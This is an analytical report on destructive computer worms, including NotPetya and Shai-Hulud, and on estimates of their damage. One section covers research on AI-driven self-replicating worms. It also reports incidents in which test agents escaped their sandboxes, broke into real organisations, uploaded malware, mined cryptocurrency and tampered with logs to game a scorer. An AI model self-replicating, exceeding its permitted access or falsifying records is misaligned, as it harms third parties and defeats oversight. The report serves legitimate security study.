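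The infection counts are also uncertain. An anonymous expert at a Ukrainian security company guessed, from what he had seen at several large firms, that NotPetya had infected 500,000 computers in Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti combined this with ESET's finding that Ukraine had three-quarters of all infections to get a worldwide total of about 670,000. An early report by TechPowerUp (2017) gave only 12,500 infected computers in Ukraine. If ESET's proportion is right, that is certainly too low as a final count, because it implies about 17,000 infections worldwide, and Maersk alone had to reinstall 49,000 machines. The true total could still be well below 670,000, which would raise the damage per machine. WannaCry's count covers only its first eight hours or so, and a higher final count would lower its damage per machine.

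The figures in the last column also measure different things. Most of the $10 billion for NotPetya consists of losses to customers whose own computers were never infected. The hospital study covered only costs to the health service.

The payload was one of several differences that could have made NotPetya more expensive than WannaCry. NotPetya disabled the whole computer, while WannaCry's victims could still start theirs. But NotPetya also used stolen passwords to infect machines that had the patch, so it could take down nearly all of a company's Windows computers. It infected 90% of the computers at one Ukrainian bank. WannaCry could not infect patched machines, but it could spread as widely where few machines had the patch, and it reportedly infected 90% of the systems at the Spanish telephone company Telefónica.

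The victims also differed. WannaCry spread across the internet to any unpatched machine it could reach. NotPetya started in companies that paid tax in Ukraine, and several of these were multinationals whose customers could not easily replace them. Stopping a port terminal or a vaccine factory is expensive whether its computers are wiped, encrypted or switched off as a precaution. However, many of NotPetya's victims were Ukrainian, and lower incomes there reduced the average cost of an infection.

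Maersk's recovery shows the payload's effect more clearly than the damage totals do. If NotPetya had only spread, Maersk would still have had to disconnect its network and clean tens of thousands of machines, and its ports might have stopped for a day or two. But it would not have had to search worldwide for a copy of its directory, because its 150 domain controllers would still have held one.

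## Shai-Hulud, 2025 and 2026: destruction as a threat against clean-up

Shai-Hulud is a family of worms named after the giant sandworms in the novel *Dune*. Unlike NotPetya, which destroyed data unconditionally, it deletes files only under certain conditions. Its makers have changed those conditions since September 2025 but kept much the same way of spreading, so its versions differ mainly in their payloads.

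### How stolen credentials carry the worm

Programmers build software partly from packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that they download from public registries. The largest registry for the JavaScript language is npm. One package often relies on many others, and installing it installs those too. To publish a new version, a package's maintainer usually needs a token, a string of characters that works like a password.

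When somebody installs an infected package, Shai-Hulud searches the machine for tokens and other credentials. If it finds one that can publish to npm, it adds itself to the victim's packages and publishes new versions, which infect whoever installs them. How far it spreads therefore depends on whose credentials it finds. In November 2025, two popular packages accounted for over 60% of infections, according to *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz.

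The worm spreads partly by stealing publishing tokens. It also steals cloud keys and, in some versions, cryptocurrency wallets. These are mainly useful to the thieves, so stealing them is part of the payload.

### From theft to deletion

The first version, in September 2025, only stole credentials. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) reports that it infected over 500 packages and looked for credentials to the big cloud services and to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It sent these to the attackers and also posted stolen credentials in public GitHub repositories (project folders).

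A second version appeared on 24 November 2025 and could delete the user's home directory, the folder that holds their files and settings. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) says it did this only if it found no way to send out stolen data and no token to spread with. Check Point's *Shai-Hulud 2.0* says the worm wiped files when it detected containment or analysis. The two accounts are compatible, because cutting a machine off from the internet to contain or study the worm would also have stopped it from sending out data or spreading.

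Unit 42 (2025), the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, called this "punitive sabotage", though the owners of the affected machines had usually done nothing against the worm and simply had no credentials worth stealing. The November worm deleted files only where it had already failed to spread, so the deletion barely reduced its reach, whereas Witty ruined machines that could still have spread it.

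Part of the payload didn't work. Wiz found that the file meant to hold secrets from victims' cloud services was always empty, probably because an error with any one provider stopped the whole routine.

### Counting the November wave

SecurityWeek's *640 NPM Packages Infected in New ‘Shai-Hulud’ Supply Chain Attack* gives about 640 infected packages, Check Point 621, Datadog 796, and Securelist's *Shai Hulud 2.0, now with a wiper flavor* more than 800. Researchers were counting while the worm was still publishing packages, and each firm kept its own list. Datadog's total is among the highest partly because it combined the lists of seven firms.

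The counts of GitHub repositories vary more. Datadog found over 14,000 repositories of stolen data under more than 500 user accounts on about 25 November. Unit 42 reports over 25,000 across about 350 users, and Wiz had collected over 30,000 by the start of December. Datadog relied on a public archive of GitHub activity that, according to Wiz, can miss up to half of events. Unit 42 dates the first reports of this wave to early November, which is probably a mistake, since Datadog and Wiz both give 24 November.

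None of these figures is a count of victims. The number of repositories overstates the number of victims because an automated build system may install the same package many times a day, and each time the worm could create another repository with the same contents. When the worm found no GitHub credentials on a machine, it posted the data through an earlier victim's account, so counting user accounts gives too low a number.

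Wiz came closest to counting the infected machines. It retrieved about 24,000 files describing the systems the worm had run on, and about half were unique. That suggests roughly 12,000 different systems, about as many as Witty infected, though a temporary system can be counted as new each time it starts.

Only 23% of the infections were on developers' own machines. Most of the rest were on build systems, which often run in temporary containers that hold copies of code stored elsewhere. If the worm had deleted a home directory there, the owner could usually have recreated almost everything in it by running the job again.

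### Deleting files when somebody revokes a token

A company can make a stolen credential worthless by revoking and replacing it, which it can't do with a leaked document. If it does so before the thieves use the credential, it recovers completely. Revocation is therefore the standard first response. Judd and Nahorney (2025), who handled several infections from the November wave, list it first among their remedies in *Stories from the SOC*. A security executive quoted by SecurityWeek warned that any delay could lead to rapid spread. Even so, Wiz found that over 60% of the leaked npm tokens still worked about a week after the outbreak.

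A version released on 11 May 2026 turned this response against the victim. It belonged to a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud, for which a cybercrime group known as TeamPCP claimed responsibility. According to Unit 42, the worm left a program running that checked every minute whether the stolen GitHub token still worked. If somebody had revoked the token, the program deleted the user's home directory. The program shut itself down after 24 hours.

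The attackers got into the first packages in a new way, by exploiting weaknesses in the automated publishing system of TanStack, a popular set of web development tools. But the way the worm spread from there had changed much less than its payload. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* notes that the worm itself "hasn't changed": once it has valid credentials, it still tries to get into every package those credentials can reach.

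The May version came close to the "coercive" payload that Weaver and colleagues had described in 2003, but it stole the victim's credentials before it threatened the files. A victim who revoked the stolen token risked losing the files, but leaving it active to protect them let the thieves keep using it.

The threat could only deter victims who knew about it, and researchers learned of it by reading the code. Victims who revoked the token without knowing would have lost their files, though the thieves would also have lost the token. Knowing about the threat would have made victims pause, giving the thieves more time. TeamPCP may have wanted that time, wanted to destroy evidence on the machine, or acted out of spite. Akamai saw the May wave as a first sign that the group was moving from theft to extortion, because a ransomware gang called Vect had announced a partnership with TeamPCP. But neither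 Akamai nor Unit 42 describes a ransom demand connected to the deletion.

### What responders advised

The new advice was to disconnect an infected machine before revoking its tokens. SANS Internet Storm Center, writing about a later wave with the same trap, told victims to isolate and clean the machine before touching "a single token". Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* describes how one software company prepared in May. The company scanned all its computers centrally and planned to disconnect any infected one, copy its disk and confirm that the deletion program was inactive before replacing credentials. It found no infected machines, so it did not need the plan.

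heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* instead passed on a recommendation from the security company Socket to replace all secrets immediately. Following this advice would have been right in November, but in May it could have caused a victim to lose their files.

Disconnecting one laptop takes minutes, so the new order need not cause much delay. The delay is longer for a company that doesn't yet know which of its machines has the worm, and the stolen tokens keep working while it looks. Grafana Labs, a software company infected on 11 May, later had what it calls a ransom incident. Outside investigators found no evidence that the intruders had tampered with the software it delivers to users. For such a company, thieves with working credentials are probably a greater danger than an erased home directory, since developers usually keep shared copies of their code. A programmer working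 alone without backups might reasonably fear the deletion more.

Victims also don't fully control when a token stops working. On 19 May, npm cancelled every token that could publish packages without a second login check, according to VPN Central's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack*. The deletion program watched GitHub tokens, not npm ones, so the cancellation should not have triggered it.

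IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) describes cases handled by the security firm Sygnia in which companies had published infected packages and also used them internally, so a restored system could install the infected package again and bring the worm back. Sygnia advised them to delete the infected package and also to use trusted sources to rebuild the systems that produce their software.

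### Evidence of wiped machines

Nobody appears to have published a count of the machines wiped by any version of Shai-Hulud. Techzine's *Shai-Hulud 2.0’s impact appears vast as NPM ecosystem struggles to cope*, citing Wiz's researchers, says the November deletion does not appear to have been widely activated. Judd and Nahorney describe stolen keys but no erased files. MITRE's *Shai-Hulud* (2026), an entry in a standard catalogue of attack methods, lists data destruction among the worm's behaviours but does not state how many people it affected.

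This is weak evidence that deletion was rare. The worm posted the stolen data on GitHub, where researchers could count the thefts, but a deleted folder leaves no public trace. Still, hundreds of programmers losing their files at once would probably have attracted attention. The known harm from Shai-Hulud is therefore theft and the work of responding to it.

### A wiper for Iranian machines

TeamPCP had already used a more openly destructive payload in March 2026, in a worm that researchers call CanisterWorm. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the worm spread through poorly secured cloud services and wiped machines set to Iran's time zone or to Farsi. If such a machine had access to a cluster, a group of computers managed together, the payload would destroy data on every computer in the cluster. ThaiCERT's *New “CanisterWorm” Malware Targets Kubernetes via npm* (2026) adds that the attackers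 also put the worm into more than 45 npm packages.

Unlike NotPetya's makers, TeamPCP put the geographical limit in the payload. The limit was crude, because a Farsi speaker in Los Angeles might also have met the condition.

Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, told Krebs on Security that nobody could reliably tell whether the wiper had destroyed any data. It was active only briefly over one weekend, and the attackers kept removing and changing it. He thought the Iranian target might be "just their way of getting attention". TeamPCP normally stole data for money, so we can't reliably predict its payloads from its motives.

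### The release of the code

On the evening of 12 May 2026, the day after the TanStack attack, the full code of Mini Shai-Hulud appeared in public GitHub repositories. The copies soon came down, but other people could have saved them by then. Akamai could not confirm that the code was identical to the worm that had hit TanStack. The released code contained advice to future operators, which suggests that whoever released it expected others to use it.

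After the code was published, TeamPCP's choices no longer limited what the worm could do. Anyone with the code already has a way to spread a worm through npm and only has to decide what it should do to each victim. Publication also makes it harder to infer an attacker's motives from the code, because the person who launches a worm may not have written its payload.

Unit 42's timeline shows how much the spring waves varied in size.

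| Start of wave | First packages infected | Packages infected | Popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2026 | Tools for SAP business software | 4 | about 570,000 downloads a week together |
| 11 May 2026 | TanStack | 169 on the first day | over 12.7 million a week for one package alone |
| 19 May 2026 | AntV, a set of charting tools | 323 in about an hour | about 1.1 million a week for one package alone |
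| 1 June 2026 | Red Hat cloud services | at least 32 | about 80,000 a week together |

The four SAP packages had about seven times as many weekly downloads as the 32 from Red Hat, so the number of packages is a poor measure of an attack's reach. Weekly downloads don't measure infections either, because a malicious version may be available for only a few hours.

The June wave, called Miasma, came after the release, and Unit 42 could not tell whether TeamPCP or a copycat was responsible. JFrog, a software security company, found that Miasma kept much of the earlier payload, including the program that deletes files when somebody revokes a token.

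In August, a variant called ChainDrop infected more than 400 packages, according to Microsoft. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives a count about three times as high. The 400 packages had two billion monthly installs combined, according to Muncaster (2026) in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*. Smaller waves followed. In September, a payload researchers had already documented reappeared in four npm releases after 111 days, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*.

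The trap for victims who revoke tokens has also persisted. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) describes it in a package infected on 8 October. In *Shai-Hulud Descendant Surfaces in Malicious Ruby Gem That Steals Credentials*, Pandya (2026) reports finding it on 6 November in a package for Ruby, a different programming language with its own registry.

These later attackers could have replaced the payload with a simple wiper, but according to the reports, they kept stealing credentials. They may have wanted to make money from the credentials, or found it easiest to reuse code that worked. They also had to keep stealing some credentials, because the worm needs stolen publishing tokens to spread.

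## AI-driven worms and spreading AI agents in 2026

From the Morris worm to Shai-Hulud, people wrote the instructions that each worm followed. In 2026, researchers built worms that use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to work out how to spread as they go. The researchers kept these worms in closed networks and gave them no destructive payload, so the experiments mainly provide evidence about how far such worms can spread. Tests that went wrong, in which AI agents broke into real organisations, provide some evidence about what AI systems do once they are inside a machine.

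### The University of Toronto worm

An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of ways into a machine, so patching a few flaws stops it. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm that instead works out an approach to each machine it reaches. It uses an open-weight language model, which anyone can download and run without the maker's involvement. The model is small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip most AI models need.

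The researchers released the worm 15 times in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. Each time, they left it alone for seven days. On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 machines (70%) and ran a copy of itself on 20.4 (62%). The copies made further copies, for five generations on average and seven at most.

Only 44% of the worm's attempts to take over a machine succeeded, but other copies kept retrying the machines that earlier ones had failed to enter. The worm was slow because it needed hundreds of model outputs for each target. It took about five days to reach half of the network, while Slammer infected over 90% of its targets in ten minutes.

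Guan and colleagues call the worm self-sustaining because it can run its model on machines it has infected. In the 15 main runs, however, the researchers ran the model for every copy on a shared pool because they had only 30 GPUs. In a separate test, the worm set up its model on an infected machine and started a copy there in 22 of 32 attempts. The researchers argue that the shared pool did not inflate the number of infections, since a copy that can't set up its own model can use one already running elsewhere. But they concede that the pool may have made the worm look faster than it would be if it had to find its own computing power.

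### A network built to be vulnerable

Guan and colleagues had planted at least one flaw in every machine. No machine ran software to detect or block intruders, and each could reach all the others. The researchers wanted to measure how well the worm adapts to different machines, not how well it finds the few weak ones in a well-defended company.

Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' security by attacking them, told Fortune (2026) that real companies have monitoring, login barriers and other obstacles that could greatly change the outcome, but he still considered the research an important warning. David Lie, a computer security professor, called it a "wake-up call" in Scientific American. Lie works at the same university as the study's lead authors, who thank him for his feedback, but he had no direct part in the study.

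The 62% is therefore a share of vulnerable machines, and Slammer infected a larger share. But the Toronto worm exploited many different weaknesses, so a real company might have far more machines vulnerable to it than to an ordinary worm.

The researchers also made the worm weaker than an attacker might. They left out anything designed to hide it or make it hard to remove, and they did not let it use commercial AI services. Its model dated from 2025 and was much less capable than the best available.

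O'Reilly had made a similar objection to a May 2026 study in which the AI safety group Palisade tested whether AI models could break into other computers and copy themselves there. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes him comparing the test environments to "soft jelly". According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the success rate on the whole task rose within 12 months from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's best models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's. Soft targets can make all of these figures too high, but they don't explain why later models did so much better than earlier ones.

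### What the Toronto worm shows about payloads

The researchers designed the worm to compromise as many machines as possible without human help. Their software led the model through finding a machine, starting a copy on it, and moving on to the next target. The model never had to decide what else to do with a machine. The experiment therefore shows how far such a worm can spread in a vulnerable network, but not what the model would do with the machines if it could choose.

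An attacker would probably not leave that choice to the model. Guan and colleagues point out that someone who runs an open-weight model on machines they control can override its training to refuse harmful requests. Such a person could give the worm a wiper, as NotPetya's makers did. People can also use AI to build ordinary worms. Halstead and Righetti estimate that data-damaging worms would plausibly cause billions of dollars in extra damage a year if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite exploits.

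A worm that runs its model on infected machines needs only some of them to keep working, so it could still carry a destructive payload. Only five of the 33 machines in the test network counted as GPU machines, and copies of the worm on the other 28 had to use a model running elsewhere. If the worm had taken over GPU machines as often as the rest, and set up its model on them as often as it did in the separate test, only two or three machines would have been running its model.

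Wiping those two or three machines would cripple the worm, unless it also had computing power outside the network, as Guan and colleagues assume it does at the start. Wiping any other machine would remove only the copy on that machine. So the worm's need for working hosts protects few of its victims, and only while it is still spreading.

Keeping hosts working matters more for a slow worm than for a fast one such as Witty. A worm that takes days to cross one company's network would lose much more of its spread if it ruined each machine on arrival. But a slow worm can still spread before doing its damage if its payload has a delay, as the one in Klez did.

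Victims of an AI-driven worm might also find it harder to learn what it had done. Reading the Morris worm's code was enough to show that it carried no payload, but a worm directed by a language model could do different things on different machines, and its code would not show what it had done on each one. The Toronto worm sometimes rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, though nobody had told it to improve itself. The researchers therefore checked each machine directly instead of trusting the worm's own logs. A company with thousands of infected machines might have to do the same before it could rule out lost or altered data.

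A worm that can rewrite itself might also remove limits its makers built in, such as the time-zone and language check in TeamPCP's wiper. But a model could also make a payload more selective. Guan and colleagues suggest that a state could combine a worm like theirs with a way of telling targets apart, which NotPetya lacked.

Even without a payload, an AI-driven worm could be harder to recover from than Slammer, which could be removed with a restart and one patch. Guan and colleagues expect surviving copies of their worm to reinfect cleaned machines. If one weakness has been fixed, a copy can look for another. A company might have to shut down its whole network while it searched for unknown weaknesses.

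### Anthropic's warning about smart devices

The Toronto worm needs GPUs, which most household devices don't have. On 12 October 2026, the AI company Anthropic warned about worms that wouldn't need them. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) concluded that small AI models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. Such a worm would be hard to stop because it would have no central point to shut down. But it would spread slowly, taking days to double in size. If it doubled every three days, it would take two months to grow from one device to a million.

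Anthropic first tested whether a language model could run on cheap hardware. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers split a Google model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the whole model. The model ran, but *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) gives its speed as 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or roughly 1,000 words an hour.

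In another experiment, the researchers put a worm on one of eight cloud computers configured to behave like Android devices. They told it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when they combined them. They were better at setting up a model when earlier copies had left notes for later ones. Their success rate on that task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84%. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

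Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that Anthropic had "engineered" the experiment to succeed. According to Nolan, Kurtzer pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the researchers told the programs to spread, and that the target machines required no login. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) adds the complaint that the controlling model ran elsewhere, as it did in the main Toronto runs.

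Because the AI was instructed to spread, the result is not good evidence that AI systems would spread of their own accord. The instruction matters less for a worm that a person releases on purpose, because that person would give it the same instruction. Anthropic accepts that the missing logins are a problem in either case. Saxton quotes its researchers as saying that the open access makes their results an upper bound and that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

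Zhou and Freeman also write that a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would "become part of the malware payload". They seem to use "payload" for everything the worm carries. The weights mainly help the worm spread, and by themselves do little to a device except use its memory and processing power. But the same model could also determine what the worm does to the device. An Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026) suggests that such worms could adapt their payloads to each target. Anthropic's experiment did not test this, because its worm only had to spread and set up models.

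Wiping a television box would do much less damage than wiping an office computer. The box holds few files that its owner would miss, and replacing a million boxes would cost about $55 million. The greater risk may be to other people's systems. Mirai, for example, an earlier worm that infected smart devices, installed software for flooding websites with traffic.

A worm that had to split its model across many devices would also depend on each of them more than the Toronto worm depends on most of its hosts. If 15 devices each held a different piece of the model, losing one would stop the model until another device took over its piece. Using the devices to flood websites would suit such a worm better than wiping them, because flooding leaves them running.

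### AI agents that broke into real organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. The evaluation organisation METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to understand how the test was scored.

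OpenAI at first said the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder. The investigators' account, which gives a different motive, is based on more outside scrutiny, but they had only six days at OpenAI, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. The agents' records are therefore an imperfect guide to why they acted.

The findings about motive leave open whether the agents damaged anything at Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes efforts lasting several days to trick the scorer into accepting cheats, including attempts to tamper with logs. Altering a log corrupts data even if the only purpose is a better score, so an agent whose actions are not aimed at destruction may still damage particular records that hinder its task.

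Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. As in 1988, the operators' mistake exposed other people's computers to their program. Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reports that one model uploaded malware, which 15 systems downloaded and ran before it was removed.

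Live Science mentions an earlier case in which researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba said an experimental agent had escaped its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining requires working computers, and so does finding out how a test is scored. Neither case shows what an AI system would do if someone told it to destroy data, or if it could reach its aim faster by wiping machines and was indifferent to the loss. Whether the reasons that led human attackers to hold back would apply to such a system is a separate question.

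## Payload, reach and recovery compared across the cases

The damage a worm does can mean its total cost or how well victims recover. The evidence that payload mainly determines damage is much stronger for recovery than for total cost.

The table covers the worms described so far that infected real organisations, along with ILOVEYOU, which combined wide reach with damage to data.

| Worm | Reach | Payload | Cost estimate and its quality | Recovery |
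|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | 1,000 to 6,000 machines | None | $100,000 to $10 million; one researcher's rough range | Most sites within two days; no lost files |
| ILOVEYOU, 2000 | About 50 million | Corrupted documents | $8.8 billion; mi2g, method unpublished | Documents came back only from copies |
| Slammer, 2003 | At least 75,000 | None | About $1 billion; mi2g, probably ten times too high or worse | Restart and patch |
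| Welchia, 2003 | Total unknown; disrupted 50,000 US Navy computers | Removed a rival worm and installed a patch | None with a published method | The Navy contained it within about a day |
| Witty, 2004 | About 12,000 | Overwrote random parts of the disk | None with a published method | Reinstall, and restore files from backups if there were any |
| Conficker, 2008 | About 10 million | Remote control, used for spam and fake antivirus programs | None with a published method | Full recovery possible, but many owners never removed it |
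| WannaCry, 2017 | About 230,000 in the first eight hours | Encryption that its makers could reverse | $1 billion to $4 billion; rough inference | Rebuild machines and restore files from copies |
| NotPetya, 2017 | About 670,000, possibly far fewer | Wiper disguised as ransomware | About $10 billion; order of magnitude only | Two to three months at Maersk |
| Shai-Hulud, November 2025 | Roughly 12,000 systems | Stole credentials; deleted files if it could neither send data out nor spread | None with a published method | Revoke the credentials; few known deletions |
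| Shai-Hulud, May 2026 | 169 software packages on the first day; machines unknown | Stole credentials; deleted files if somebody revoked a token | None with a published method | Isolate the machine, then revoke the credentials |

Half of the rows have no usable cost estimate, and the figures for ILOVEYOU and Slammer both come from the London firm mi2g. With so few estimates, nobody can calculate how much of the difference between these worms is due to their payloads. The other evidence on cost comes from a larger collection of published figures and from models of unreleased worms.

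### The largest damage figures

Tom Johansmeyer, a researcher on cyber insurance, collected public damage estimates for cyberattacks since 1998 that reportedly cost more than $800 million. In Halstead and Righetti's analysis of his dataset, only four of the 17 major worms damaged data. The two with the largest estimates, MyDoom at $67 billion and SoBig at $65 billion, were email worms that did not. SoBig used infected machines to send spam, and MyDoom used them to flood the websites of companies such as Microsoft. If these figures were right, each worm would have cost more than six times as much as NotPetya without damaging data, and the payload could hardly be the main determinant of total cost.

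The figures are not credible. Johansmeyer warns that their origins are poorly documented. Where sources disagreed, he used the higher number, because he wanted to show that cyber risk is smaller than many people argue, even if the high estimates are right. That was sensible for his purpose, but it makes the dataset a bad way to rank worms. His figure for SoBig is more than twice the highest estimate from the 2003 congressional hearing, where estimates varied widely.

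Halstead and Righetti trace many of the very large early estimates to mi2g. They cite a 2006 study which argued that the firm had a financial incentive to inflate its numbers, because high figures attracted the press and customers. In a 2004 message to network operators, Donelan listed mi2g's figures, including $37.1 billion for SoBig and $22.6 billion for MyDoom, and called the firm well known "but not necessarily well respected". Adjusting for the rise in American prices since then, roughly 70%, would bring SoBig close to the figure in the dataset but MyDoom only to about $38 billion, so somebody must have raised the MyDoom estimate for another reason.

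Mi2g's figures also look odd per machine. ILOVEYOU destroyed documents on about 50 million machines, and mi2g put its damage at $8.8 billion, or $176 per machine. SoBig infected tens of millions of machines. Even if it also reached 50 million, mi2g's total of $37.1 billion comes to $742 per machine, about four times the ILOVEYOU figure, although SoBig sent spam and did not destroy documents. Jammed mail systems might explain some of this gap, but nobody can check how much.

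Halstead and Righetti show how much the total depends on mi2g's data. They start from Johansmeyer's 1999 figure and apply the much slower growth in the survey by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI. This gives $4 billion for all the major attacks of 2003, compared with the $120 billion implied by mi2g's data. Reducing the estimate for SoBig in the same proportion gives about $2 billion, within the range for WannaCry. The survey is also an incomplete record of losses, so this correction is only rough.

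SoBig may therefore have cost more than NotPetya or less than a tenth as much, so the dataset neither supports nor refutes the claim about payloads. Even with better figures, it couldn't show whether destructive worms usually cost more than harmless ones, because it leaves out every worm with a low reported cost.

### The worst-case model without a destructive payload

Weaver and Paxson's model gives a clearer view of the payload's share, because it prices each kind of loss separately. They did not run it for a worm that leaves data and hardware alone, but their formula and prices make this easy to do. The last two terms drop out, which leaves:

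damage per machine = $20 for repair + (hours lost × $35)

With their 16 hours of lost work, this gives $580 per machine, or $29 billion for 50 million machines. A worm with no destructive payload would therefore still do 56% of the damage in their $52 billion baseline.

However, they chose 16 hours for a worm that wipes disks. If owners could remove a harmless worm faster, the total would fall almost in proportion. The figures below are new calculations from their formula, not results from their paper.

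| Hours lost per machine | Damage per machine | Over 50 million machines | Share of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $580 | $29 billion | 56% |
| 8 | $300 | $15 billion | 29% |
| 4 | $160 | $8 billion | 15% |
| 1 | $55 | $2.75 billion | 5% |

The payload's share of the damage is therefore between 44% and 95%, depending on how many hours a typical machine loses, which nobody has measured. The cases suggest that one hour is too low for a fast worm that also jams networks. Most sites took up to two days to get rid of the Morris worm, though they first had to work out what it was, and the Navy needed about a day to contain Welchia. Slammer's victims could restart and patch a server much faster than that, but many also had to wait for the network to clear. If a typical machine loses between 8 and 16 hours, the destructive payload accounts for between 44% and 71% of the total damage.

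The payload multiplies the damage by between two and four. If it destroyed the data on every machine instead of one in ten and spared the hardware, the damage would be $2,580 per machine, more than four times the $580 from a harmless worm that wasted the same working time.

Payload has a large effect on the damage per machine, but reach varies far more. ILOVEYOU infected about 4,000 times as many machines as Witty. The most extreme payload the model allows, which ruins the data and hardware of every machine, costs $5,180 per machine, only 94 times as much as an otherwise harmless worm that wastes one hour. The number of machines infected is therefore the best place to start when explaining why one past worm cost more than another.

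If a particular worm had carried a more destructive payload, its reach would have been the same, except for any spread lost by disabling hosts before they could infect others. The payload alone could then have doubled the damage or multiplied it several times.

### The Bashe scenarios

CyRiM's *Bashe attack* (2019) estimates the damage from a hypothetical ransomware worm. CyRiM was a research project on cyber insurance in Singapore, with Lloyd's as a partner. The 2019 estimate seems to test the payload's effect directly, because it includes versions of the worm with and without a wiper. The worm arrives by email, spreads through the company's network, encrypts files and mails itself to everyone in the victim's address book. In the harshest version, it also deletes the company's backups.

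| Version of the worm | Companies infected | Total loss | Loss per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypts files, attacks one operating system | 250,000 | $85 billion | $340,000 |
| Encrypts files, attacks two operating systems | 501,000 | $159 billion | $317,000 |
| Encrypts files and deletes backups, attacks two operating systems | 613,000 | $193 billion | $315,000 |

Adding the wiper raises the total by $34 billion, but the number of companies also rises by 22%, so the loss per company falls slightly. Taken at face value, this would mean that a company loses nothing extra when a worm deletes its backups.

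The link between infection and loss in CyRiM's results is an artefact of how it built the model. The biggest loss is interrupted business, which the model calculates from the share of a company's machines that the worm infects. A company with less than a tenth of its machines infected loses 5% of its revenue for the first five days, while one with more than 40% infected loses half. The loss then shrinks to nothing over at most 30 days. These percentages are the same in every version, and no step in the published calculation accounts for whether the company still has its backups.

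The other cost estimates also leave out the wiper's effect. Cleaning a machine costs the same whether or not its owner has anything to restore. Victims pay to decrypt the same share of infected machines in every version, although a company without backups would have a much stronger reason to pay. The economic total has no category for lost data. Lost business, clean-up and losses passed on to other firms therefore each rise by 20% to 22%, in line with the number of companies.

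CyRiM assumes that the extra infections in this version occur because the attackers send more emails and employees are more likely to open them, not because of the wiper. The whole $34 billion comes from wider reach, and the scenarios do not estimate what a wiper would add.

CyRiM estimates the cost of lost data only in its advice to insurers, which assumes that each company spends $500 per computer to recreate the data on five key computers. That total of $2,500 is less than 1% of the average loss per company, and would come to about $1.5 billion if every infected company claimed it. The study puts insured data losses at $2.5 billion, even though it estimates that only about 53,000 infected companies would have insurance and make a claim, so the $2.5 billion must include something the study does not explain. The study also describes most of the deleted data as permanently lost, so the low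 cost per company looks more like a gap in the model than a judgment that backups hardly matter.

### Worst-case versions of the 2017 worms

Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion in 2017, about ten times what NotPetya did. The changes they consider mostly affect reach. WannaCry could have lacked the web address that a researcher registered to stop it, NotPetya could have spread between organisations as WannaCry did, or either worm could have exploited a flaw that had no patch yet.

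The web address is a borderline case because, in their account, a machine that could contact it did not encrypt its files. Removing the check would therefore also have made the payload act on more of the infected machines. But none of these changes would have made the payload more harmful to the machines it ran on.

Halstead and Righetti tried several ways of scaling up the damage from WannaCry, whose infections were doubling about every 1.2 hours. Eight more hours at that rate would have meant 24 million infections and $210 billion of damage, and 13 more hours would have meant 444 million infections and $3.9 trillion. Only about 400 million machines were running old enough versions of Windows, and Halstead and Righetti consider the results too high.

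Applying the Ukrainian finance minister's unverified estimate for NotPetya to the whole world gives $408 billion, a figure they distrust.

Their lowest figure starts from a Ukrainian official's statement that about 5% of the country's computers were beyond repair. The same share of the world's two billion computers would be 100 million. They allow $500 to replace each one and give a total of $25 billion, but the correct product is $50 billion. Neither total includes lost work.

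The researchers have good reasons to settle on an estimate well below their highest results and to consider damage above $200 billion less plausible. A worm cannot keep doubling, because its copies increasingly reach machines that are already infected. The researchers expect the spread to slow sharply once a third to a half of the vulnerable machines are infected, which gives defenders time to disconnect and patch the rest.

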